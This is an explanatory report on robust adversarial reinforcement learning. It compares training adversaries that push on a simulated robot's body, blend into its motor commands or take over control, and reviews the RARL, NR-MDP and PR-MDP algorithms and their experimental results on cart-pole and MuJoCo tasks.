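# What the adversary may do in robust reinforcement learning: pushing the simulated body, altering actions, or taking over control

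## What does it mean to train a policy against an adversary, and what can the adversary be allowed to do?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program called the policy reads the state of a system, issues an action and receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning adds a second policy during training, the adversary, which earns reward when the first policy, the protagonist, does badly. The adversary can interfere with the task at every step. Designers hope that a protagonist trained against well-chosen problems will also cope with those a real machine meets, such as a gust of wind, a worn motor or a load heavier than expected. The designer has to decide how the adversary can interfere. It may push on the simulated body, alter the protagonist's actions, or take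 over the controls for some steps.

The example throughout is a small task in which a policy must balance a pole hinged to a cart on a straight track. The policy drives the cart left and right to keep the pole from falling over. The state consists of four numbers, the position and velocity of the cart and of the pole. The action is one number, the force of the cart's motor.

### From one model to many

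The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, builds it from a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward r for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P. If the system is in state s and the policy chooses action a, the next state s′ follows the distribution

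s′ ~ P(· | s, a).

"Markov" means that s and a are enough to fix this distribution; the earlier history adds nothing. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a probability distribution over actions. Its quality is the expected discounted return

J(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

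For a robot, P usually comes from a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move under forces. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that training on the physical machine is slow, expensive and dangerous, and that the resulting shortage of data leads to policies that fail when, for example, the friction changes. But the simulator's physics never quite match the world's. The policy maximises J under one P and then has to work under another, and this does not guarantee a good return under the second, even when the two models are close. Performance in the unmodified training environment, with no adversary present, is called nominal performance, and a policy with high nominal performance can still drop the real pole.

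One response is domain randomization, which varies the simulator without using an adversary. The training program draws physical parameters such as mass and friction at random, and the policy learns to do well on average over the draws. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim as showing the policy so much variation that the real world looks like one more variation. The designer still has to pick the ranges, and *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) notes that the benefit depends on that choice. A good average return can also hide rare failures, as when a policy balances the pole for 95 of 100 masses and drops it for the other five.

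The robust Markov decision process puts the worst case in place of the average. The designer writes down an uncertainty set 𝒫 of plausible transition models and looks for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable of them:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) credits this formulation to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) and Iyengar (2005), and illustrates it with a vehicle whose mass may lie anywhere in some range. One can read the problem as a game in which the designer first picks a policy, and then an adversary, sometimes called "Nature", picks the model.

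In the classical version, the adversary picks a model only once, before the first step. In an example from Grand-Clément, a system returns every second step to a state with two actions. One action leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1, the other to a bad state that gives none, and the two models in the uncertainty set disagree about which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability each time, which guarantees half the possible return. A policy with memory chooses at random once, sees which state follows, and thereafter always chooses correctly. With γ = 0.9, this raises the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to about 4.3. A policy can therefore learn about a fixed error in the model and exploit it, but it can't do this against an adversary that chooses afresh at each step.

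Robust MDPs are also hard to use. For an arbitrary uncertainty set, calculating the worst-case return of even one given policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Researchers usually assume rectangularity, which means that the worst case at one state does not restrict the worst case at another. Tessler and colleagues object that, even then, it is unclear how to obtain the uncertainty set for a real robot or how to extend the methods to neural networks.

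### The game between protagonist and adversary

A learned adversary removes the need to list the models. The framework for it is the two-player zero-sum Markov game, which Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought into the field in 1994. In each state s the protagonist chooses an action a from its set A, and the adversary chooses w from a set W of its own. The next state depends on both:

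s′ ~ P(· | s, a, w).

There is one reward function, r(s, a, w). The protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r, so whatever one gains the other loses. Writing μ for the adversary's policy and J(π, μ) for the protagonist's expected discounted return, the max-min objective is

max over π of min over μ of J(π, μ).

The goal is to find the protagonist with the highest return against the adversary that is worst for it. If W has only one element, the adversary has no choice to make, and the game is an ordinary MDP. Under suitable conditions on the action sets and the dynamics, swapping the max and the min doesn't change the result. The game then has a definite value, attained at a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

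Every MDP has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, but a Markov game may not, because a predictable player can be exploited, as anyone who always plays rock loses to paper. Littman showed how much this can matter with a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. A policy trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs, against a randomly moving player won 99.4 per cent of its games against such a player. Littman then froze the policy and trained a challenger specifically to beat it, and the policy lost every game. A policy trained against a copy of itself with minimax-Q, a variant that plans for the opponent's most damaging reply, won 37.5 per cent of its games against its own challenger. Perfect play should break even in a fair game, so that policy had not finished learning either, but it was far harder to exploit.

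Training against a learning adversary was not enough to produce a robust policy in this experiment; the algorithm also had to be capable of finding one. A second pair of ordinary Q-learners had trained against each other, and the resulting policy also won no games against its challenger. The policies failed mostly because they were restricted to deterministic play, which a challenger can always block in this game.

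This game is closely related to the robust MDP. When the adversary's policy μ is fixed, the protagonist faces an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's behaviour is part of the dynamics. Varying μ over every policy the adversary could have gives a set of transition models, so choosing W implicitly chooses an uncertainty set. Grand-Clément makes the correspondence exact for rectangular sets that are compact and, where the players move simultaneously, convex. However, the uncertainty set can include more than the modelling error it was meant to cover. If the simulator has the wrong mass for the pole, the mass is wrong by the same amount in every state. An adversary that can imitate this error at each step can also imitate a pole that becomes heavier when it leans left and lighter when it leans right, so the protagonist must prepare for that as well.

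### Origins in control theory

The idea of treating an inaccurate model as an active adversary comes from control engineering. H-infinity control concerns a feedback loop with an unknown disturbance w coming in and an error z going out, where z is whatever the engineer wants to keep near zero. The theory measures the loop by its worst-case gain. In the discrete-time form that Lee and Lee use, the squared gain is

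sup over w ≠ 0 of (Σ‖z‖² / Σ‖w‖²),

the largest ratio of total squared error to total squared disturbance that any disturbance can bring about.

The same analysis applies to a faulty simulator, because a modelling error drives the real state away from the predicted one, as an outside disturbance could. An engineer can therefore treat the error as a disturbance generated from the system's own output by some unknown mapping. By the small gain theorem, if the gain from w to z is at most g, the loop remains stable for every stable mapping whose own gain is below 1/g. Morimoto and Doya add in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that such disturbances can be strongly correlated, so the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold, which is a reason to train against an adversary rather than random noise.

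Morimoto and Doya carried the idea into reinforcement learning in 2000, with a journal version in 2005. They trained an actor against a "disturber" under the augmented reward

r(s, a) + g²‖w‖²,

which the actor maximises and the disturber minimises. The second term works as a price. A push of size w benefits the disturber only if it lowers the actor's ordinary reward, now and later, by more than g²‖w‖². If g is too small, disturbance becomes so cheap that the game has no solution.

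They tested the method on a simulated pendulum. In a simplified linear version, the learned value function and policies almost exactly matched the analytical solution from H-infinity theory. In the full task, the motor had to swing the pendulum up from below and hold it upright. Both the robust controller and a standard one learned this with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. With a mass of 3 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded but the standard one failed. But under the original conditions, the standard controller needed fewer swings, an early sign that robustness can reduce nominal performance. These results come from one pendulum and one changed setting, so they show that the effect can occur but provide little evidence of how often it does.

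Such games can be solved exactly only for systems with few dimensions. Later work, beginning with RARL, the force-based method of Pinto and colleagues, trains two neural networks against each other in the hope of getting close to the equilibrium. This loses the guarantee that an exact solution provides, because a trained adversary may not find the most harmful w. The protagonist's return against that adversary is therefore only an upper bound on its return in the true worst case.

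### Three places to interfere

In the cart-and-pole task, the protagonist receives the state and issues a motor command. The motor drives the cart, and the simulator computes how the cart and pole move and sends the new state back to the protagonist. An adversary can push the cart or pole in the simulator, alter the command before it reaches the motor, or take over from the protagonist and issue commands itself.

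A force adversary acts on the physics. While the motor drives the cart, the adversary presses on the pole:

s′ ~ P(· | s, a, w), with ‖w‖ ≤ F.

Here w is a force on a point the designer chooses, F is the largest force the designer permits, and w = 0 gives the undisturbed task. The set W need not resemble A. In RARL's version of this task, the protagonist balances the pole with a one-dimensional force, while the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the pole's centre.

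An action-perturbing adversary acts on the command between the protagonist and the motor. Both players choose from the same set of motor commands, and the motor executes a blend:

s′ ~ P(· | s, (1 − α)a + αw), with w in A.

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the adversary's share of the action. Tessler and colleagues call this game the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), although the adversary chooses the "noise" deliberately.

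A takeover adversary leaves the protagonist's command whole on most steps and discards it on the rest:

s′ ~ P(· | s, a) with probability 1 − α, and s′ ~ P(· | s, w) with probability α.

This is the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP) from the same paper, and α is now the probability that the adversary's command goes to the motor. In RARARL, the risk-averse method of Pan and colleagues, the protagonist and the adversary instead take turns driving, each for its own set number of steps.

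The last two rules can have quite different effects even with the same α. Suppose the motor accepts commands from −10 to +10 newtons, the protagonist commands +6, the adversary chooses −10, and α is 0.1. Under the blend, the motor delivers 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4 newtons whenever the two make these choices. Under takeover, it delivers +6 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The average is again 4.4, but the protagonist trained under the blend must handle a motor that is always somewhat weak, while the one trained under takeover must handle a motor that usually works perfectly but occasionally applies full force in the opposite direction.

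Adversaries can also corrupt what the policy observes. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists rewards and the policies themselves as further targets. This report covers the choice among adversaries that act on the body or the controls.

Under the blending and takeover rules, the adversary changes only the command that enters the simulator's original model P, so the next state is always one that some permissible motor command could have produced. The force rule needs a larger model that also takes w as an input. A motor command moves the cart and pole together in a relation fixed by the mechanics, and a push on the pole breaks that relation. Pinto and colleagues saw this freedom as the point of their method. They considered giving both players the same action space, which they compared to a student and an instructor fighting over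 a dual-control car, but preferred an adversary with "super-powers" that could target weaknesses the designer knew the protagonist had. Two years later, Tessler and colleagues objected that such methods require access to the simulator and control over it, and lack theoretical guarantees.

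## How does an adversary that pushes on the simulated body work?

RARL applies forces to the simulated body to stand in for errors in the simulation. This draws on an idea from control engineering, that an error in the model acts like an outside disturbance. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot meets extra drag wherever it touches the ground. Pinto and colleagues wanted a walking policy trained on carpet to cope with ice, but they thought it infeasible to list every parameter that might differ between training and use. They hypothesized that a policy able to withstand every disturbing force would also withstand such changes.

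To make this precise, they began with a policy's return J(π, P) under a transition model P that varies at random over plausible physics. Maximising the average of J would allow rare disasters, so they aimed at the conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst cases:

E[ J(π, P) | J(π, P) ≤ Q ],

where Q is a low percentile of the returns. For a policy that balances the pole at 95 of 100 masses, setting Q at the fifth percentile leaves only the five masses at which the pole falls.

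An earlier method, EPOpt, varies masses, frictions and other parameters and trains on the trajectories that fall below a chosen percentile of performance. RARL keeps the parameters fixed and has the adversary produce bad trajectories by applying forces. With the force limit F set to 0, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising F makes the training cases worse, much as lowering the percentile does in EPOpt. This is only an analogy, since the RARL paper has no formula that converts a force limit into a percentile. The analogy also fails for very large F, because a strong enough adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task.

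Applying random forces would be simpler, but there are so many possible combinations of state, action and force that random sampling would try only a small share of them. If the adversary is fixed, the protagonist can learn to defend against only that adversary's patterns. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained the adversary too, and likened this to hard-example mining, in which a classifier trains mostly on the examples it gets wrong.

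### The alternating algorithm

RARL trains two neural networks, the protagonist π and the adversary μ, in turns:

1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze μ and run the two policies together in the simulator. At each step both read the same state s, the protagonist issues motor commands a, the adversary issues forces w, and the simulator applies both and returns a reward r and the next state.
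3. Keep only s, a and r from these runs, and update π to raise the total reward. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, with new runs each time.
4. Freeze π and run the two policies together again. Keep s, w and −r, and update μ to raise the total of −r. Repeat this a set number of times as well.
5. Return to step 2, and continue for a set number of rounds.

One player is frozen in each half of a round, so training the other is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any reinforcement learning algorithm will work. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much a single update can change the policy. Each player had a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training took 100 rounds on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks.

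Training the protagonist and adversary in turns avoids solving for an equilibrium at every data point. Older methods for Markov games do solve for one, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) trace the alternation to fictitious play in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. Fictitious play is a heuristic from game theory that often works in practice but doesn't guarantee convergence. In its classical form, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past play, whereas a RARL player responds only to its opponent's latest version. A protagonist can therefore lose its defence against a push that the adversary has stopped using.

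The order of the turns also matters slightly. The adversary updates last in each round, so the final protagonist has never trained against the final adversary, although that adversary has trained against it.

### Where the forces act

Pinto and colleagues used five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. All but the pendulum task reward forward movement. They fixed in advance where the adversary could push on the body, and the adversary chose the direction and size of each force at every step.

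| Task | Body | Protagonist's controls | Adversary's forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pole on a cart | 1 | 2D on the pole's centre (2 numbers) |
| HalfCheetah | Torso with two legs | 6 | 2D on the torso and on each foot (6 numbers) |
| Swimmer | Three links in a viscous fluid | 2 | 3D on the body's centre (3 numbers) |
| Hopper | Torso with one leg | 3 | 2D on the foot (2 numbers) |
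| Walker2d | Torso with two legs | 6 | 2D on each foot (4 numbers) |

The adversary doesn't always have more numbers to choose than the protagonist. On Hopper and Walker2d it has fewer. Its advantage lies in where the forces enter the mechanics, which is easiest to see on the cart and pole. Let θ be the pole's tilt from the vertical, l the distance from the hinge to the pole's centre, u the motor's force on the cart, and w₁ and w₂ the horizontal and upward parts of the adversary's force. The forces that enter the equations of motion are then

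along the track: u + w₁

around the hinge: l (w₁ cos θ − w₂ sin θ).

The motor's force u appears only in the expression for the track, so it can turn the pole only by accelerating the cart underneath. The adversary's force appears in both expressions. If the protagonist sets u = −w₁, it cancels the push along the track but still has to move the cart to undo the turning effect on the pole.

Walking robots give the adversary more ways to apply forces that the agent cannot apply directly. HalfCheetah's six motors are at its joints, so none of them can directly lift the torso or push it backwards, but the adversary can do both.

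Pinto and colleagues preferred this asymmetry to the shared controls of a dual-control car for two reasons. First, it lets engineers use domain knowledge. An engineer who knows that a walking robot is most vulnerable where its feet meet the ground can have the adversary push there, so it doesn't have to learn this during training. Second, an adversary in a simulator isn't bound by the limits of the robot's hardware. Their examples of such "super-powers" included suddenly changing mass or the friction coefficient in the middle of a run.

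The experiments tested only part of this argument. The adversaries applied forces but never changed a mass or a friction coefficient, and none shared the protagonist's action space. The results can therefore show that training against well-placed forces helps, but not that the asymmetry was the reason.

### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues used TRPO without an adversary as the baseline. Because training runs vary widely, they trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. They noted that on hard tasks such as Walker2d, only a small fraction of ordinary runs produces a stable walk.

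They first compared the methods without any disturbance. The best RARL policy scored 5444 on HalfCheetah, about 7 per cent above the best baseline policy's 5093, and 5854 on Walker2d, about 8 per cent above the baseline's 5418. It scored slightly lower than the baseline on Hopper (3590 against 3614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). Both methods reached 1000 on the pendulum.

These figures are for the best policy of each method, so they are a poor guide to a typical run. RARL's average over all 50 runs was higher on all four locomotion tasks, including Hopper and Swimmer, where its best policy was behind. On those two tasks the gain must therefore have come from the weaker runs, and on Hopper the scores also varied much less from run to run. The improvement was a surprise, because robustness is usually expected to reduce nominal performance, as it did on Morimoto and Doya's pendulum. The pushes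 may have knocked the protagonist out of poor gaits in which ordinary training would have got stuck. RARL may also have used more simulation for the same number of rounds, because each of its rounds includes extra runs for the adversary.

In the next test, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist, trained a new adversary against it, and measured how well the protagonist performed. RARL's policies did better than the baseline's. This is the same demanding kind of test as Littman's challengers in toy soccer, but it favours RARL, whose protagonists had trained throughout under the same kind of forces applied at the same points. Pinto and colleagues attributed the result to this training.

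The tests with changed physics are more informative, because neither method had trained for them. The policies learned with standard values, such as a torso mass of 3.53 for Hopper and 6.36 for HalfCheetah, and were then tested with other masses. RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the baseline's on the pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Swimmer was left out because mass hardly affects it. When the friction changed, the baseline's reward fell sharply on the three walking and hopping tasks, and RARL's fell less. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better for most combinations. The paper reports these results as curves and heatmaps and gives no summary number for the size of the advantage.

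Later replications have been less favourable. Reddi and colleagues trained RARL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer learning algorithm, on 15 MuJoCo tasks and deliberately gave the adversary strong forces. RARL scored 10.1 per cent higher than SAC alone when physical conditions such as mass and friction were changed, but 5.7 per cent lower on their measure of performance, which their plots show against a newly trained adversary. They attribute the losses to forces so destabilising that they interfered with learning.

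The 2017 comparison also lacked a policy trained under random pushes, so it couldn't show whether the adversary had to be learned. Lee and Lee included one in 2026. They trained all their policies with the learning algorithm DDPG: one with no disturbance, one under RARL, and one under a random sideways force with a standard deviation of 3. The score is a cost, so lower is better.

On a single pendulum under a constant push of 6, the cost (lower is better) was 28.8 after training with no disturbance, 28.5 after training with RARL's learned adversary and 41.0 after training with random forces. With the least favourable combination of cart and pole masses, the costs were 19.4, 21.9 and 39.2 respectively. The learned adversary was clearly better than random forces in both tests, but compared with no disturbance it was only slightly better in the first and was worse in the second.

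The result was different on a harder task with a second link hinged to the top of the first. Training with random forces did better than RARL for test pushes of up to 2 and for eight of nine mass combinations, while RARL did better under pushes of 4 and 6. However, the random and adversarial forces used in training weren't matched in strength. On the single pendulum, the random force exceeded the adversary's limit of 2.5 about 40 per cent of the time. Two pendulum tasks can't settle the question, but they show that a learned adversary isn't always better than random forces.

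### What the adversary learned to do

Pinto and colleagues also looked at the forces that their trained adversaries chose. On the pendulum, when the cart stood still and the pole was already leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further in the direction of the lean. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole forwards, in the direction of travel. The protagonist then had to speed up to stay under the pole, and on a short track this could carry the cart out of bounds. The protagonist could have countered a push against the motion by slowing the cart, which would also have made the situation safer.

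On Hopper, the adversary pushed horizontally to hold the robot back while the robot's foot was in the air, and pushed upwards while the foot was on the ground. Friction can't exceed the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot to the floor, so the upward push reduced the foot's grip when the robot needed it to push off. The adversary could therefore reproduce part of the effect of a slippery floor without controlling the friction coefficient.

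This fits the idea that forces can imitate errors in the physics, and may help explain why RARL's policies coped better with changed friction. But the evidence is only a few illustrated moments from two tasks. Pinto and colleagues didn't measure how often the adversaries used these tactics, or whether the protagonists' robustness depended on them.

### What the designer has to supply

The designer of a force adversary must decide where it can push, and a poor choice leaves weaknesses untested. In 2017, Hopper's adversary could push only the foot, so the protagonist never had to recover from a push to the torso. Letting the adversary push in more places closes such gaps, but it gives the adversary more forces to learn to control and makes it stronger at the same force limit.

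The limit is harder to choose because it can't be measured directly from the robot. Each task needs its own value, since a force that barely disturbs a heavy torso can throw a light pole over. The 2017 paper doesn't list the values it used, so its results are difficult to reproduce exactly. Pinto and colleagues did warn that very large forces bias the training data and make learning unstable.

Finally, the simulator has to accept outside forces on individual parts of the body. MuJoCo does, though the designer still has to modify each task. A closed simulator that takes only motor commands can't apply such forces, and a physical robot would need a device built to push it. Tessler and colleagues based their objection on the fact that an adversary that works through the protagonist's commands needs none of this.

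### Force channels in 2025 and 2026

The basic method has changed little. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes the push as a second input to the dynamics, chosen by an adversary that sees the same observation as the protagonist. Papers differ in their contact points, limits and training schedules.

Many of the newer experiments reuse the set-up of Reddi and colleagues, which moved RARL to the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of MuJoCo tasks. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use the same forces with their own methods of stabilising training. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library that collects robust learning algorithms under one interface, stays closer to the contact points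 used in 2017.

| Body | Pinto and colleagues, 2017 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | Chen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Pole's centre | Pole, limit 0.005 | Not included |
| Hopper | Foot | Foot and torso, limit 1.0 | Foot, limit 5 N |
| Walker | Both feet | Both feet, limit 1.0 | Both feet, limit 5 N |
| Cheetah | Torso and both feet | Torso and both feet, limit 1.0 | Torso and both feet, limit 5 N |

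The two papers by Wu and colleagues give no unit for their limits, so one can't compare them directly with those of Chen and colleagues. Within Wu and colleagues' set-up, the pole's limit is 200 times smaller than the others. The 2026 paper explains that in highly sensitive environments a low cap keeps the protagonist's policy from collapsing completely. It also repeats the 2017 argument for asymmetry, that an adversary with its own action space can disturb the dynamics strongly. If Hopper's torso has the mass given in 2017, 5 newtons is about a seventh of its weight.

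Lee and Lee's adversary chooses only one number, a sideways force of at most 2.5 on the pole or 5 on the upper link of the double pendulum. Leaving out the vertical force matters little near the upright position, because sin θ is close to zero there and a vertical force would barely turn the pole. Reddi and colleagues added a more natural push: a four-legged robot has to cross a maze while the adversary blows wind across one part of it. The RARL policy failed to reach the goal. The policy trained with Reddi and colleagues' method, which gradually makes the adversary more capable, learned to anchor one leg to the ground and walk with the other three.

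The learning algorithm has also changed, which alters the data a protagonist learns from. TRPO uses each batch of runs once and discards it. SAC, which both papers by Wu and colleagues use, stores past steps in a memory and learns from them repeatedly. In the 2026 paper, each player gathers five episodes of up to 500 steps in each of 200 rounds. That is at most 500,000 steps, and the memory holds a million, so a protagonist in the last round can still learn from its encounters with the first round's adversary. This may reduce the risk of forgetting old defences, although some of the stored experience comes from adversaries that no longer exist. The 2025 algorithm also reverses the order of the turns, so the protagonist trains last and faces the final adversary.

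RobustRLlib shows how much tuning the method still needs. On the three locomotion tasks, the adversary acts from the start and the players take equal turns. On PointMaze, where a particle must reach a goal, the force limit is 10 newtons, and the adversary has a warm-up of 50,000 steps and applies no force with probability 0.25. The protagonist also gets two blocks of updates for each one of the adversary's. On CarRacing, the adversary pushes on the car's hull. The limit is 5 when the players learn with PPO, a widely used relative of TRPO, but 2 when they learn with TRPO, even though the car and the contact point are the same. A suitable force limit evidently depends on the learning algorithm as well as the physics, so a designer can't work it out from the strongest likely gust or knock alone.

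In one of the library's tasks, FetchReach, RARL's adversary alters the protagonist's actions instead of applying a force. The task is to move a robot arm's gripper to a target, and the protagonist's commands specify the gripper's movement in space. The adversary adds a contribution of up to 0.1 to these commands. The algorithm is still called RARL and still trains the players in alternating blocks.

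## How does an adversary that alters the protagonist's actions work?

An action-perturbing adversary alters the protagonist's motor commands, and it has two common forms. In the blended form, the motor executes a weighted average of the two players' commands. In the additive form, the adversary adds a small bounded change to the protagonist's command. The two forms are nearly equivalent except when the protagonist drives its motors at full power.

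### The blended form

The blended form is the NR-MDP of Tessler and colleagues. With a and w for the protagonist's and the adversary's commands, both from the set A, the simulator executes

u = (1 − α)a + αw.

The next state and the reward both depend on u alone. If the reward includes a penalty for energy use, for example, energy that the adversary wastes also lowers the protagonist's reward. The set A must be convex, so that a blend of two permissible commands is always permissible. This holds for a motor with a continuous range, but not for a choice between "left" and "right", which have nothing in between. The designer sets only one number, α, and α = 0 restores the ordinary task. Lee and Lee note that the rule itself limits the adversary's influence.

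The adversary's deliberate disturbances can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. With the cart's 10-newton motor and α = 0.1, the adversary can push with at most 1 newton. Ten random 1-newton pushes, each equally likely to go left or right, typically add up to a net push of about 3 newtons. An adversary can push the same way all ten times, for a total of 10 newtons, or reverse direction whenever the pole starts to recover.

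### Why the best policy may have to randomise

As in other Markov games, a predictable protagonist can be at a disadvantage in an NR-MDP. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-step game. Commands lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is u², the square of the executed command. The game is like steering around an obstacle straight ahead, where passing on either side is fine but going straight is bad.

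Suppose α is 0.1. If the protagonist always plays a = 1, the adversary chooses w = −1. The executed command is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. Always playing −1 gives the same reward, and any command nearer to zero gives a lower one.

Now let the protagonist choose between +1 and −1 by tossing a fair coin. The adversary knows the protagonist is using a coin but can't see how it lands. The expected reward is

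½(0.9 + 0.1w)² + ½(−0.9 + 0.1w)² = 0.81 + 0.01w².

A push that hurts the protagonist when the coin lands one way helps it equally when the coin lands the other way, so the terms in w cancel. The adversary can do no better than w = 0, and the protagonist earns 0.81. For any α up to 0.5, the best fixed action earns (1 − 2α)², while flipping the coin earns (1 − α)². At α = 0.5, the adversary can cancel any fixed command, but flipping the coin still earns 0.25.

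The coin helps here because the reward is lowest in the middle. If the reward is instead a concave function of the command, with a single peak, randomising gains nothing in a one-step game, because playing the average command does at least as well. For the coin to help, the adversary must also choose w without seeing a. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) defines action perturbation more broadly, with an adversary that receives the protagonist's chosen action as an input. Such an adversary would choose w = −1 when a = +1 and w = +1 when a = −1, and the coin would earn only 0.64.

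The example also shows that strong duality, the property that swapping the max and the min leaves the result unchanged, can fail for deterministic policies. The protagonist gets 0.64 if it has to commit to a command first. If the adversary has to commit first, its best choice is w = 0, and the protagonist gets 0.81. No pair of fixed commands is an equilibrium, because whichever side the protagonist picks, the adversary pushes against it, and the protagonist would then gain by switching sides. Allowing both players to randomise makes the two values equal. The PR-MDP, in which the adversary sometimes takes over completely, always has a deterministic optimal policy.

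### From the exact algorithm to neural networks

When the number of states is finite, an exact algorithm called policy iteration can solve the NR-MDP. Each round has two stages:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, find the protagonist's best policy against it, and compute the value v(s) of every state for this pair of policies.
2. Choose a new adversary by solving a one-step game in every state: min over μ of max over π of E[ r(s, u) + γv(s′) ].

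According to Tessler and colleagues' analysis, each round multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, this guarantees only that the error halves every 69 rounds.

The second stage is the difficult one. In the PR-MDP, the simulator executes either a or w, so the most harmful w does not depend on a, and a single minimisation finds it. In the NR-MDP, the harm that w does depends on a. For example, pulling the steering to the left hurts only a driver who is passing the obstacle on the right. Each improvement step is therefore a separate max-min problem over randomised policies, and a single gradient step does not solve it.

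For neural networks, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, an algorithm that trains a deterministic policy with the help of a critic. The critic is a second network that estimates Q(s, u), the expected return after executing u in state s if both players then follow their current policies. Let θ be the weights of the protagonist's network π and φ those of the adversary's network μ. The gradients of the return J are

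∇_θ J = (1 − α) E[ ∇_θ π(s) ∇_u Q(s, u) ]

∇_φ J = α E[ ∇_φ μ(s) ∇_u Q(s, u) ],

where u = (1 − α)π(s) + αμ(s), and the average is over the states that the two players visit together. The factor ∇_u Q measures how the return changes when the executed command changes slightly. The other factor measures how a player's command changes with its weights. The protagonist moves its weights up its gradient and the adversary moves down its own. Since both use the same critic, the adversary adds only one network to the training program.

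In the one-step game, this method can miss a better action. Suppose training starts at a = 0.5 and w = 0, so that u is 0.45. The reward u² rises with u, so the protagonist raises a until it reaches 1, and the adversary lowers w until it reaches −1. Both then stop, with a reward of 0.64. With w still at −1, the protagonist could earn 1 by jumping to a = −1, but the gradient reflects only the effect of small changes, and every small change the protagonist can make lowers the reward.

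Tessler and colleagues describe the deep version as a heuristic for the NR-MDP. Both of its networks are deterministic, so the best policy may lie outside the class it searches. Neural networks also only approximate what the exact algorithm computes, which removes the guarantee of convergence. The training scheme itself comes from their algorithm for the PR-MDP, where the guarantee holds if every computation is exact. In tuning runs on Hopper, slight changes to the NR-MDP's settings could change its performance radically, though the method beat ordinary DDPG on most of the MuJoCo tasks they tried.

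In *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to get closer to a randomised equilibrium by adding Gaussian noise to every gradient step. The noise keeps the weights moving, so that they sample from a distribution over policies. They justified this with a small game in which the protagonist picks x, the adversary picks y, and the reward is x²y² − xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If xy starts above 0.5, plain gradient steps end on the curve xy = 0.5, where both players' gradients are zero although neither player is making its best choice. With noise, the players move off the curve and, on average, towards the equilibrium.

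Kamalaruban and colleagues then trained policies for eight MuJoCo tasks with α = 0.1 and tested them without an adversary but with changed masses and friction. Adding noise gave more robust policies than plain gradients, including on the inverted pendulum, where Tessler and colleagues' approach had done worse than ordinary training. But the comparison favoured the new method, because they picked the best of 24 noise settings for it on each task and the best of only six settings for plain gradients. They also found that noisy training without an adversary did as well as, or better than, plain gradients with one, so much of the gain may come from the noise in the weights. The final policies were deterministic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot benefits from randomising its actions.

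### The additive form and the limits of the motor

In the additive form, the simulator executes

u = a + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every component i.

Each component of the action is the command to one motor, and ε is the largest change the adversary can make to it. Researchers first used this form to attack policies that were already trained. In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) compared an attacker that chose each change δ separately with one that planned several steps ahead and could save its budget for when it would do the most harm. With the same total budget, the attacker that planned ahead reduced the reward significantly more.

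If the largest command is 1, the blend (1 − α)a + αw is the sum of a command of at most 1 − α from the protagonist and a push of at most α from the adversary. An NR-MDP is therefore an additive game with ε = α in which the protagonist has permanently lost a share α of its motor's power. With the cart's 10-newton motor, the adversary can bring about the following ranges of force.

| Protagonist's command | Blended form, α = 0.1 | Additive form, ε = 1 N, clipped at 10 N |
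|---|---|---|
| 0 N | −1 to 1 N | −1 to 1 N |
| 6 N | 4.4 to 6.4 N | 5 to 7 N |
| 10 N | 8 to 10 N | 9 to 10 N |

In the middle row, a protagonist under the blended form can get the additive form's range of 5 to 7 newtons by commanding 6.67 newtons instead of 6. It can't compensate this way at full power, because it is already commanding the maximum force.

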